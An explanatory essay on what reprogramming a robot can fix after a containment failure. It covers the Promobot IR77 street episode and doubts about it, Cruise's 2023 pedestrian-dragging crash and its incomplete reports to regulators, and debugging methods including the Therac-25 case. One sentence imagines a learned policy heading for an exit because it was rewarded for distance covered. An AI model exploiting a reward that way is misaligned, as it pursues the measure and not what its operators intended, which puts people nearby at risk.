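# Reprogramming a robot after a containment failure: what engineers can and cannot guarantee

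## What does reprogramming a robot change?

A robot that works around people has limits on where it may go and what it may do. Containment is whatever keeps the robot within those limits. It includes physical barriers, such as a fence or a shut gate; software boundaries, such as a line on the robot's map that its route planner may not cross; and permissions, such as the access code a delivery robot needs to call a lift. A containment failure occurs when a robot leaves its permitted area or does something it is not permitted to do. Even a robot bolted to the floor can have one, for instance by opening a valve that only a human operator may open.

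After a containment failure, the maker usually changes the robot's software and puts the robot back to work. People call this reprogramming, but the word covers several different operations. Whether the failure goes away depends on which operation the engineers chose and which part of the machine it affected. For example, the makers of a Russian service robot said in 2016 that they had reprogrammed it twice without success, though nobody outside the company has confirmed much of the story.

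### Promobot IR77

Promobot, a company in Perm, builds wheeled, roughly human-shaped robots that greet customers, answer questions and show advertisements. In June 2016 it was testing a unit with the serial number IR77. By the company's account, which the website Laughing Squid published in translation, the robot was moving around the test site without an operator when an engineer opened the gates on his way to work and forgot to shut them. The robot detected no obstacle and rolled out. It travelled about fifty metres and stopped in the roadway when its battery ran out. The engineer didn't notice for about 40 minutes.

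A second incident followed within weeks. Oleg Kivokurtsev, a co-founder, told the Mirror that the company had "changed the AI system twice" and might have to dismantle the robot, according to Global News' *Runaway Russian robot may be scrapped*. In a statement to Sputnik News, quoted in New East Digital Archive's *This freedom-loving robot keeps trying to escape a Russian lab* (2016), he said that the engineers had "cross-flashed the memory" of IR77 twice, but that the robot would still "persistently move towards the exit".

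Outside evidence covers only a small part of this. The BBC's *Russian 'runaway robot' causes traffic jam* describes a video in which the robot stands in a busy road beside a traffic policeman until a person wheels it away. This supports the claim that a Promobot stood in a street, but only the company has explained how it got there, and the details vary. Kivokurtsev told Dormehl, in *Russian robot escapes from lab, disrupts traffic, causes chaos in the streets*, that the engineer had left an office door open, and did not mention a site gate. Global News dates the event to 14 June, while Inverse's *Russia's Runaway Robot Might Get Put Down After It Escaped the Lab* gives 17 June.

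It is unclear whether IR77 escaped a second time. Live Science's *Artificially Intelligent Russian Robot Makes a Run for It … Again* cites the Mirror in reporting a second attempt after the robot was reprogrammed. Inverse mentions a second escape in its headline but has no video of one. The New Daily reverses the order, saying the robot first got as far as the yard and reached the street the second time. Enterprise's *Robot escapes from Russian lab, did not take over the world* (2016), drawing on the Washington Post, puts the two events minutes apart. In that version, IR77 was supposed to roam a room for an hour and then return to a set spot, but it went through an open door. A programmer brought it back, and soon afterwards it reached the street.

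If Enterprise has the order of events right, nobody reprogrammed the robot between its two exits, and only Kivokurtsev's remarks support the claim that two repairs failed. He told Sputnik that the robot was heading for an exit, but he did not say it went through.

There is also a fair chance that the company staged the incident. BGR's *That Runaway Russian Robot Was Probably A PR Stunt* points out that the robot's screen is lit in pictures where its battery is supposedly dead. Earlier videos show the robot moving at about one mile an hour over smooth floors, whereas the way to the street had kerbs of an inch or two. The company's photographs also lacked the embedded data that would show when they were taken and with what camera. Muoio, in *A robot fled its testing site*, noticed that the company's blog post about the accident opens and closes with plugs for upcoming product showings.

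Promobot's founder, Aleksei Iuzhakov, denied staging anything and answered several of these points in Atlas Obscura's *Is the Internet's Favorite Robot a Fraud?*. He wrote that separate batteries power the screen and the motor, which is plausible. He also wrote that the robot can climb kerbs of up to four centimetres, which covers much of the range BGR estimated, an inch or two (2.5 to 5 centimetres). His claim that the photographs lost their data during uploading is weaker, because BGR found the same kind of data intact in the company's earlier posts. The reports also disagree about who published the video. The Washington Post (2016) credits a witness, while BGR could find it only on Promobot's own account.

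BGR concedes that none of this is proof, but a later episode gives reason to doubt the company's word. In January 2019, just before the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, Promobot announced that a self-driving Tesla had destroyed one of its robots after the robot "missed its way" onto a roadway (Dezeen, *Robot run over by self-driving Tesla on way to CES*). The Moscow Times (2019) collected observations that, in the company's video, the robot seems to start falling just before the car arrives and a rope appears to trail away from the scene. The blog post *Tesla in autopilot whacks a robot at CES (or does it?)* put the odds of a publicity hoax at 99%, although the company insisted to its author that the collision was real.

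If the 2019 collision was staged, that would not prove the 2016 escape was staged too, but it would make the company's unsupported claim that reprogramming failed twice less credible. We can therefore learn very little from IR77 about how often reprogramming fails. The case is still useful because we can take the company's story at face value and ask what each possible change to the robot could have done.

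### The parts of a robot's software

Engineers have divided mobile robot software in much the same way for decades. *Алгоритмическое и программное обеспечение автономного транспортного робота* ("Algorithms and software of an autonomous transport robot"; Istratov, Vnukov and colleagues, 1982) treats vision, route planning and motion control as separate subsystems. Sensing turns raw readings from cameras, lasers or bumpers into a description of the surroundings, such as "free space ahead for three metres". Planning uses that description to pick a path towards a goal. Motion control converts the path into wheel speeds and corrects them many times a second, so the robot stays on the path even when one wheel slips.

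These parts draw on stored data. A robot that has to return to a particular place needs an estimate of its position and usually a map on which to mark it. The datasheet for MobileRobots' *Seekur*, an outdoor research vehicle, lists the usual inputs, which are satellite positioning, an inertial sensor, a laser range finder and a count of wheel rotations. The software combines these into a continuously updated position, which it uses to plan a route around obstacles. Memory can also hold data unrelated to movement. Kivokurtsev told Dormehl that a Promobot stores the names of people it has met and the questions they asked.

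Some robots do part of this work with a learned policy, a neural network trained on data or by trial and error to turn what the robot senses into actions. Its behaviour is encoded in millions of numerical weights, so no engineer can point to a line of code that makes the robot turn left.

Safety functions, such as an emergency stop button or a bumper switch that cuts power to the motors on contact, limit harm whatever the main software does. Engineers try to keep them independent of that software so that a mistake in the route planner cannot disable them. No published account mentions a safety function acting on IR77, which stopped because its battery ran out. A robot without power is harmless enough in a laboratory but becomes an obstruction in a traffic lane.

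### From fault to failure

A fault is a flaw in code, data, hardware or design that can make a robot misbehave. A failure is the misbehaviour an onlooker would see. A chain of steps usually connects the two, and *Duke Dusty 2 & Roomba Research*, a robot builder's working log, records a short one. The robot steered using a laser scanner that measured distances in many directions. Some readings came out as zero, and the software treated them as real distances, so it misjudged which obstacle was closest. The software also divided by the closest distance to make turns sharper near obstacles, so it ended up dividing by zero. The fault was a few bad numbers that the code accepted without checking, and the failure was that the robot could not steer properly around the laboratory's chairs. When every reading is valid, the same code works and nobody sees anything wrong.

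That is one reason why a repair aimed at what people saw can miss. The other is that different faults can produce the same failure. Engineers speak of a failure mode, meaning a kind of failure, such as entering a closed lane or, for IR77, moving to the exit. At least five quite ordinary faults could produce that last one:

- The planner steers towards the largest open space, and a doorway opens onto more space than any wall.
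- The position estimate is off, so that the spot to which the robot should return appears to lie beyond the door.
- One wheel is slightly smaller than the other, and the robot drifts to the same side on every run.
- A sensor misreads the door, perhaps because it is glass, as free space.
- A learned policy earned its reward in training for distance covered, and the way out offers the longest run.

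On video all five would look alike. Each calls for a different repair, and new planning code would do nothing about a worn wheel.

### Five kinds of change

People use "reprogramming" to describe several kinds of change, which affect different things. The last entry below concerns the operating domain, which is the set of places, times, speeds and weather conditions in which a robot is allowed to work.

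| Change | What it touches | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version | The program code in the robot's permanent memory | Sensors, motors and the building; often the stored maps and user data too |
| Altering a setting or map | A number or boundary that the software reads | The code that reads it, and any error in the robot's estimate of its position |
| Rewriting a rule | A hand-written instruction, often in the planner | Sensing, and so every case in which the sensors mislead the rule |
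| Retraining a learned policy | The weights of the neural network | The hand-written code around the network, and separate safety functions |
| Narrowing the operating domain | The conditions under which the robot runs | The fault itself |

Before the June exit, Promobot had set the robot to move on its own and avoid obstacles, and an open gate did not count as an obstacle. By the company's account, the navigation software worked as designed. Live Science reports that Promobot even called the outing a successful test because the robot hurt nobody and came back undamaged. The fault lay in the test setup. Apparently only the gate marked the edge of the site, so once it was open, nothing in the robot's software distinguished the yard from the street.

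Kivokurtsev's talk of flashing suggests that the engineers replaced the stored program, possibly with an earlier version. This is a routine job. In ICreateRobot's *Firmware Flashing*, a manual for an unrelated robot, the user connects the machine to a computer, chooses a version of its firmware (the program in its permanent memory) and clicks a button, and the new code overwrites the old. After flashing, the engineer could still forget to close the gate, and no alarm would sound when the robot went through it. An earlier version might have helped indirectly. The company was testing a new positioning system, and older software may not have let the robot move around by itself at all, which would prevent the failure by removing the function being tested.

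The effect also depends on which memory the engineers rewrote. Erasing the names and faces of visitors would have left the steering unchanged. If they replaced the steering code but a map survived in separate storage, the new code would read the old map, including any misplaced destination on it. "Cross-flashing" usually means installing firmware intended for a different model, and nobody has explained whether Kivokurtsev meant that or whether the translation introduced the word.

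A boundary on the map comes closer to addressing the June fault. If IR77 had to return to a set spot, it must have kept some estimate of its position, and the engineers could have drawn the edge of the site on the same map. If that estimate drifted by two metres, the boundary would too. Changing a distance setting would help less. The builder of the Duke robot started with a cutoff of about 0.5 metres for treating an obstacle as close. A robot that keeps that distance between its centre and everything around it stays out of gaps narrower than a metre, which include most doorways, but it could still leave through a gate wide enough for a car.

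A new rule could tell the robot to halt whenever its estimated position is outside the site, or whenever it has no reliable estimate. The second condition is useful because a lost robot is the most likely to cross the boundary without detecting it. But the rule would still depend on the robot's existing sensing. Retraining would apply only if a learned policy steered IR77, which is doubtful. Kivokurtsev did tell the Washington Post that the robot "was learning automatic movement algorithms", but that could equally describe engineers tuning ordinary code.

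Narrowing the operating domain would have been the quickest remedy for the June failure. Engineers could have allowed autonomous runs only after someone had checked the gate, or only in a closed room. This would have needed no new code, but it would have relied on the same staff who forgot the gate.

The later claim, that IR77 kept turning towards the exit after two rewrites, is harder to assess because an open gate no longer explains it. Kivokurtsev said in Global News that the company's other robots were not doing the same. If those robots ran identical software in the same room, the cause was probably peculiar to IR77, such as a sensor, a wheel or stored data that the flashing did not reach. If two rewrites had no effect, that would also suggest a cause of this kind. However, the company is not on record as saying that the other robots had the same software or faced the same test, so the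 comparison with them is weak evidence.

To go further, an engineer would need to know which software IR77 ran before and after each rewrite, and whether its maps survived. The engineer would also need logs of its sensor readings at the moment of the turn, the position its software estimated, and the goal it was pursuing. To judge whether it went to the door "persistently", the engineer would need the number of runs that ended there, the number that did not, and the same two counts for another unit, because a robot that wanders at random around a room with one door will sometimes reach the door without any fault. The press accounts contain none of this information. ScienceAlert hoped in 2016 that more details would emerge as the company got more attention. Atlas Obscura reports that IR77 had not been dismantled and next appeared in a video, interrupting people watching the opening of the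 Rio Olympics with a speech about human arrogance.

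## What happens between the incident and the patch?

A competent incident response would have settled most of the open questions about IR77 at the start, when someone could still have copied the robot's logs and noted which software it was running. Incident response is the work between a failure and the return to normal operation. Companies divide it differently, but for a fleet of robots it has about nine steps.

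| Step | Who acts | What they need | What they lose by skipping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the robot safe | The robot's own software, then a remote operator or staff on the spot | A safe state that suits the situation, and a way to stop the robot from outside | Control over further harm |
| Decide whether to stop the fleet | A senior manager, with safety engineers | A rough idea of how many robots share the fault and how often it could cause a failure | The chance to prevent a repeat by another robot |
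| Preserve the evidence | Field staff and data engineers | Custody of the robot, and a block on updates and deletion | The means to reproduce what the robot did |
| Inform those affected and the authorities | One named person who knows all the facts | A contact list and a grasp of the legal duties | Trust, and warnings that others could have acted on |
| Impose an interim restriction | The maker, or a regulator | A rule that excludes the conditions of the failure | Time to write the patch without exposing the public |
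| Assign the investigation | Management, preferably to people who did not build the part | Access to logs, staff and witnesses | An account of the cause that outsiders can believe |
| Approve the patch | A safety engineer with the power to refuse | Test results for the failure and for ordinary running | The last check against a regression, a failure that the patch itself introduces |
| Release it in stages | Release engineers | A small first group, and a rule for enlarging it | Protection of most of the fleet from a bad patch |
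| Watch, and roll back if necessary | Operations staff | The previous version, and thresholds agreed in advance | A quick way out |

The order can vary. A company may have to warn the authorities before it has copied any logs, and an interim restriction often starts as a fleet-wide stop.

Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, left an unusually full public record of its response to a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The company hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. It filed both reports with California's utilities regulator, with parts of Exponent's report blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

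### The stop manoeuvre

At 9:29 that evening, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the next lane, in front of an unoccupied Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about twenty feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

Cruise had designed that second movement as a safety measure. After a collision, the software made the car either stay put or pull over, depending on what it had hit, which side was hit and how severe the impact seemed. A frontal impact with a person should have led to an emergency stop. But the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, because the car's own body hid the rest of her. The software therefore located her beside the car, registered a side impact and began to pull the car over. The car could have stayed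 where it was, since it was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The car stopped for good only because her body interfered with the wheels as they turned, which the software registered as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to a hundred feet.

Exponent identified no hardware failure or software fault behind the crash. This uses "fault" narrowly, since every component can work as designed while the design is wrong for a person lying under the car. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) calls this a functional insufficiency and argues that the car should have waited for its remote operators before moving. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that Cruise could also have avoided the dragging by keeping a safety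 driver in the car.

The car was designed not to stop in place after every scrape because stranded Cruise cars had blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, and stopping more often would block more streets. Still, a short wait for a human does little harm when the software has just registered a collision with something it cannot identify.

Within minutes of those technical failures, Cruise's response began to fail too. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. Cruise's incident team first graded the crash as minor and raised the grade only two hours after the impact. The company had a written procedure for major incidents, but an employee told Quinn Emanuel that the team had abandoned it because it took too much manual work.

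### Why one car's failure concerns the whole fleet

Unlike human drivers, robots with identical software share its faults, so any of them is likely to behave the same way in the same situation. On 23 March 2023, a single Cruise car hit a city bus, a crash described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) from NHTSA, the national road safety regulator. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 3 April covered 300 units and put the estimated share with the defect at 100 per cent. The company's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 2 November listed 950 units and again put the share at 100 per cent, although only one car had dragged anybody.

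A fault can be limited to one machine, as IR77's may have been. But until engineers have evidence of that, the cautious assumption is that the whole fleet has it.

Early in the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a "hot fix", a quick, narrow patch. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

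Vogt may well have been right that the event was rare. Three weeks later, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. But nobody had that estimate on 3 October. Vogt had one such event in a little over five million miles of driving, and no explanation that engineers had tested. A pause of a few days would have cost Cruise some fares. Koopman thinks it would also have earned the company some credibility with its regulators.

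### What to record

Evidence starts to disappear almost at once, as robots overwrite their memory and install updates, and witnesses go home. Cruise got its car back to a depot at 1:30 a.m. and began copying the data. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14, but the system didn't alert staff until 6:28, when it had processed everything else. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the road. The remote operators in Arizona had watched the car pull over, but nobody at Cruise interviewed them until 10 October. By the time Quinn Emanuel learned of two operators who had described the crash, Cruise had laid off a quarter of its workforce. One operator declined an interview and the other didn't answer.

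Even the full video would not have explained the crash. Anyone watching it can see that the car moved off with a person underneath, but only the software's internal data reveal that it had registered a side impact. To reconstruct a decision, investigators need a record of each stage between the sensors and the wheels:

- the raw sensor readings, with times from a single clock;
- what the software made of them, including the type and position of each object and the robot's own position;
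- the movements it predicted, the action it selected, and the rule or score behind the selection;
- the commands it sent to the motors and brakes, and how the robot then moved;
- any messages to and from human operators;
- the exact versions of the program, the map, the settings and any learned policy.

Once engineers know which software versions were running, they can feed the recorded readings into the same software and see whether it repeats the behavior. They need the exact version, because even builds of the same release can differ. In the bus recall, Cruise named one affected release only up to a particular build, so two cars on nominally the same release could differ in whether they had the fault. The record is less informative for a learned policy, because there is no readable rule to log.

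Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, has argued for years that robots which live and work among people should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) called for investigations of social robot accidents as rigorous as those into air and rail accidents. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) followed with a draft open standard for an "ethical black box", a device or software module that securely stores sensor data, actuator data (what the motors did) and control decisions. It is meant for near misses as well as accidents. A near miss can expose the same fault before anyone gets hurt. The paper offers the standard as a draft for discussion, and manufacturers are not bound by it.

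The group has also staged accidents to try out the method. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore an exoskeleton, a robotic frame strapped to the upper body, and others acted out a mishap around it. Volunteer investigators interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then compared the testimony with the black box data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. Because the organisers of a staged accident know the script, they can check the investigators' answer against it. But volunteers don't have a company's reputation to protect, which became the main concern at Cruise within hours.

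### What Cruise told the regulators

More than a hundred Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. In notes for the meeting with NHTSA, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". The team still planned to play the full video and wait for questions. The engineer who played it had a poor internet connection at home, the picture kept freezing, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. NHTSA received the video file that afternoon.

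The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had a briefing the same day. DMV officials wrote in their *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played the whole video or tried to. Either way, the DMV's staff left without knowing about the dragging and did not get the complete footage until 13 October. City police, fire and transport officials saw the video uninterrupted at 3:30 p.m. and immediately asked about the car's second movement.

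The first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although the agency requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report, and two senior colleagues approved it. The ten-day update repeated the omission, and Cruise corrected it only in the thirty-day report. On the afternoon of 3 October, the company was still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

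Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution because the firm interviewed no regulators and its clients were Cruise and General Motors. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm wrote nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Ten months after the firm's report, Cruise settled a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024), in which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets set conditions.

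### From suspension to recall

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing because the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. A perfect patch would have addressed only the first problem. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* set no end date and left Cruise free to test with a safety driver. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere else, three weeks after its own engineers had raised the question of grounding the fleet.

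A narrower restriction might have worked in the meantime. Cruise could have made every car stay put after any collision until a remote operator released it. This would have required a small software change of its own and left more cars blocking lanes after minor bumps. But the software did register the collision on 2 October, so the rule would have applied.

Cruise disbanded its crisis team within a day of the crash, but its engineers spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to learn when the same thing could happen again. Exponent went through the car's recorded data frame by frame, and Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Neither firm was asked to review Cruise's wider safety practice, so neither examined whether Cruise had taken safety drivers out of its cars too early, as Koopman believes it had.

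No one had to return a car in the recall of 2 November, because Cruise and General Motors owned them all. The remedy was an update to the collision detection software. Cruise said that with this update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update addressed the dragging but not the car's behaviour before the impact, when it accelerated towards the crossing with the woman still in its lane and its software failed to register that the Nissan was about to hit her.

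Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether better driving would have prevented the car's first impact with her. Koopman, using a calculation in Exponent's report, writes that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent writes in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. In October, NHTSA had opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove safely enough around pedestrians, which covered this kind of behaviour. An engineer could therefore call the recall remedy complete while most of that investigation's questions remained open.

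### Releasing the patch

Cruise put the update on its supervised test cars first and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before service resumed. This is a simple form of staged release, in which a few robots run a patch before the rest receive it.

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, each covering 100 miles a day, and its new patch contains a mistake that causes a failure every 10,000 miles on average. If the whole fleet gets the patch at once, the company can expect ten failures on the first day. If only ten robots get it at first, the company can expect one failure in ten days, and can withdraw the patch before the other 990 install it.

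When the patch is good, the same caution does harm. If the old fault causes a failure every 50,000 miles, the 990 robots still waiting will produce about two failures a day, or twenty over a ten-day trial, that an immediate release would have prevented. Since nobody knows beforehand whether a patch is good, the best option is to keep the unpatched robots parked or restricted during the trial, so that the delay loses money instead of causing injuries. Cruise had done this by November, but only after the DMV suspended its permits.

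A staged release also cannot show that a very rare failure is gone. Ten robots at that mileage would need 27 years to cover ten million miles, the lower end of Cruise's estimate. A small trial can still catch a patch that makes ordinary operation worse.

If the patch causes problems, operations staff roll back to the previous version. They should agree beforehand on what will trigger a rollback, because after a week of good results they may be tempted to explain away a bad one. The previous version still contains the original fault, so staff have to restore the interim restriction too. If the patch changed the format of the stored map, the old program may be unable to read it. Cruise's recall report does not include a rollback plan.

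Cruise was much reduced by the time it had to release the patch. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and cancelled its expansion. Supervised driving restarted on 14 May 2024, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), which was filed that August and recalled 1,194 units because of software that predated the restart. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. The driverless service had not reopened, so nobody learned how the patch performed in the traffic Cruise wrote it for.

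## How do engineers find the cause?

Before Cruise could write its patch, its engineers had to work out why the car had pulled over with a person underneath it. Engineers usually find a cause by reproducing the failure, then changing one suspected thing at a time until the failure stops. This works well on faults that produce the same failure every time. Other faults are much harder to trace, and engineers who can't reproduce a failure may settle on a plausible cause without testing it. The maker of a radiation therapy machine did this in 1985, and more patients received overdoses.

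### Reproduce, replay, change one thing

A cause is an earlier event without which the effect would not have happened. As Zeller points out in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, nobody can rerun an election to see what decided it, but an engineer can rerun a program with and without a suspected fault. The two runs should differ as little as possible, because a change that disables the whole robot, such as draining its battery, would stop it from driving through a doorway without showing why it did.

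The laboratory robot in the first section had a laser scanner that sometimes returned zeros, which the software treated as real distances. An engineer would start by driving the robot around the same chairs until the steering failed again. That would show that the failure could recur and provide a repeatable test, but it would not show which part caused it.

Next, the engineer replays the recorded scans on a desktop computer. If the replay produces the same wrong steering command, the recorded readings and the software are enough to cause it, and the engineer can rule out the wheels and motors as the source of that command. If the replay produces the right command, the cause involves something missing from the recording, such as message timing or a value left in memory.

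A recording doesn't change in response to what the robot does, which limits replay. If the engineer's revised software steers left where the old version steered right, the remaining scans show a view the robot would no longer have. To see what happens after that point, the engineer needs a simulator that redraws the scene as the robot moves.

The engineer then runs the experiment, replacing the zeros with plausible distances and changing nothing else. If the steering recovers, and fails again when the zeros are put back, the zeros were necessary for this failure. If the engineer also changed the distance at which the robot reacts to obstacles, nobody could tell which change had helped.

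A second experiment keeps the zeros and adds a line of code that rejects them. If this also fixes the steering, both the scanner and the unchecked code contributed. The experiments can't show which one is faulty, because that depends on what each part was supposed to do. Zeller remarks that without a specification, unexpected behavior is a surprise, not an error. If the scanner's manual defines zero as "no echo", the scanner is working properly and the code is wrong.

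Engineers first need to trim long recordings. Delta debugging does this by removing parts of the input, rerunning the software and keeping any shorter version that still produces the failure. It stops when removing any single remaining event makes the failure disappear. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) gives the example of a lift system, where a day's traffic contains thousands of passenger calls but only the few just before a bad decision may matter.

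### When the failure stops after a patch

Suppose a robot leaves a room through a doorway in three test runs out of ten. Engineers install a patch, and the robot then completes five runs without leaving. Even if the patch did nothing, five clean runs would occur about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). Participants in *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) reported that some simulators gave different results on repeated runs, which makes it hard to tell whether a code change has fixed anything.

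Even if the failure really has stopped, the patch may have stopped it for a reason unrelated to the engineers' theory. Installing a patch usually means restarting the computer, which clears any errors that have built up in its memory. Weiss, Gautham and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems*, describe a Patriot air defence system whose rounding error grew the longer it ran. In February 1991 it failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers. Any patch that required a restart, even a useless one, would have made that system accurate again for a while.

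A patch can also hide a fault by stopping its effects only at a late stage. A limit on the steering angle would stop the laboratory robot from swerving, but the zeros would still reach any other program that used the scanner and could spoil its map.

Engineers can distinguish between these possibilities by reinstalling the old software, repeating the same restart under the same conditions, and checking whether the failure returns. They should do this in a simulator or a fenced area. If the failure does not return, something other than the patch probably ended it. If it returns, the patch prevents it, although the engineers may still have to find out how. Zeller adds that a change that proves the cause of one failure may not prevent related ones, so the best repair may be broader.

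### Faults that resist reproduction

All of this assumes that the same inputs produce the same behaviour, but on a robot they often don't. Many robots use ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which passes messages between programs running side by side. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a camera takes a picture every 10 milliseconds. One program finds objects in each picture, and another chooses a movement every 20 milliseconds from the latest objects found. In one run, the movement chosen at 40 milliseconds is based on the third picture. In another run, finding the objects takes slightly longer, so the movement is based on the second picture instead.

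The code and the pictures are the same in both runs. At walking pace, a robot covers little more than a centimetre between pictures, so the difference is usually harmless, but it could matter a great deal if a person's leg first appears in the third picture. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which program finishes first.

Looking for a race condition can make it disappear. The simplest way to inspect a running program is to add instructions that print its internal values, but Weiss and colleagues report that printing takes several milliseconds of processor time, which could easily change the order of events in the camera example. Pausing the program disturbs the timing even more and may damage a machine whose motors are running. Some processors have built-in tracing circuits that can send out a message in a few hundred nanoseconds, but external recorders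 typically hold only a few seconds of the full trace, so the engineer has to capture the seconds when the fault occurs.

Engineers can also remove the variation. Huang and colleagues fix when each program reads its inputs and releases its results, so a simulation always behaves the same way. *RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which gave identical results on different types of processor. Repeatability makes experiments much easier to interpret. But if the robot in the field does not follow the same fixed schedule, the simulation may never produce the order of events that caused the failure.

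Where identical runs still give different results, engineers have to count failures over many runs. Valle and colleagues cite tests of automated driving in which such differences affected 4 to 68 per cent of the tests by one measure, depending on the set-up, and up to 74 per cent by another. They adapted delta debugging, a method for shortening failing tests, to judge each shortened test over repeated runs, and tried it on a lift dispatcher and a small wheeled rover. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. When a failure appears only in some runs, it may therefore help to shorten the test before looking for the cause.

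When a rare sensor condition causes a fault, the engineer may not know what to recreate. For example, low sun on a polished floor might produce a false reading for ten minutes a day, and the robot's log would contain the reading but not the sunlight. Replaying the log would show how the software responds to the false reading, but not why the sensor produced it. Some faults also arise from the interaction between parts that work properly on their own. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) examined 121 such faults and traced them to causes such as mismatched settings, poor synchronisation and mishandled devices.

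Wear is harder to study because the robot changes between tests. Roboticists surveyed for *Results of the Survey* (2017) named loose wires and failing sensors among the causes of their robots' failures. A loose wire may lose contact only when the robot crosses a door sill, so the robot may pass every test on a workbench. Swapping parts between two robots is often the best experiment. If the failure moves to the other robot with the swapped wheel or sensor, that part is the cause.

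Software reliability researchers have names for the two ends of this range. A Bohrbug, named after Niels Bohr's simple model of the atom, causes a failure every time certain conditions occur. A Mandelbug, named after the intricate Mandelbrot set, depends on conditions so complex that its failures seem random. Race conditions are the standard example of a Mandelbug. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) classified faults found in the on-board software of 18 missions by NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Weiss and colleagues report its results for 520 faults, of which 61.4 per cent were Bohrbugs and 36.5 per cent were Mandelbugs.

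Those percentages may not apply to a delivery robot, which has different software and probably had much less testing before release. They do suggest that the ordinary method has a good chance of working on most faults, but that a substantial minority will be hard to solve with it. Grottke and colleagues note that engineers may not need to correct a Mandelbug at all, because retrying the failed operation may work, but a retry is little use once a robot has driven into the road.

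### The Therac-25 and the wrong switch

Engineers can be tempted to blame an intermittent hardware problem for a failure that nobody can reproduce, since a normal test result doesn't rule one out. The Canadian state company AECL proposed this explanation in 1985 for a failure of its Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that relied heavily on software for safety. The machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

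The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. It also had a third position, with a mirror that let the operator line up the patient using ordinary light. If the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could deliver a concentrated and dangerous dose.

On 26 July 1985, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and kept doing so until the machine locked itself after the fifth pause. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

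AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected that one of the three small switches reporting the turntable's position had failed briefly. Its engineers deliberately wired in that error and found weaknesses, including that a single wrong signal could leave the position ambiguous. They changed the design to tolerate one failed switch and made the software check the turntable's movement. AECL then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

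The experiment had shown that a switch failure could make the machine malfunction, but AECL had no evidence that a switch had failed in Hamilton. Its tests of the switch were inconclusive, and it admitted to the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner suspect that the factor of 100,000 came from combining the failure rates of the switch and other safeguards. Such a calculation would have left out software faults, as AECL's 1983 safety analysis had.

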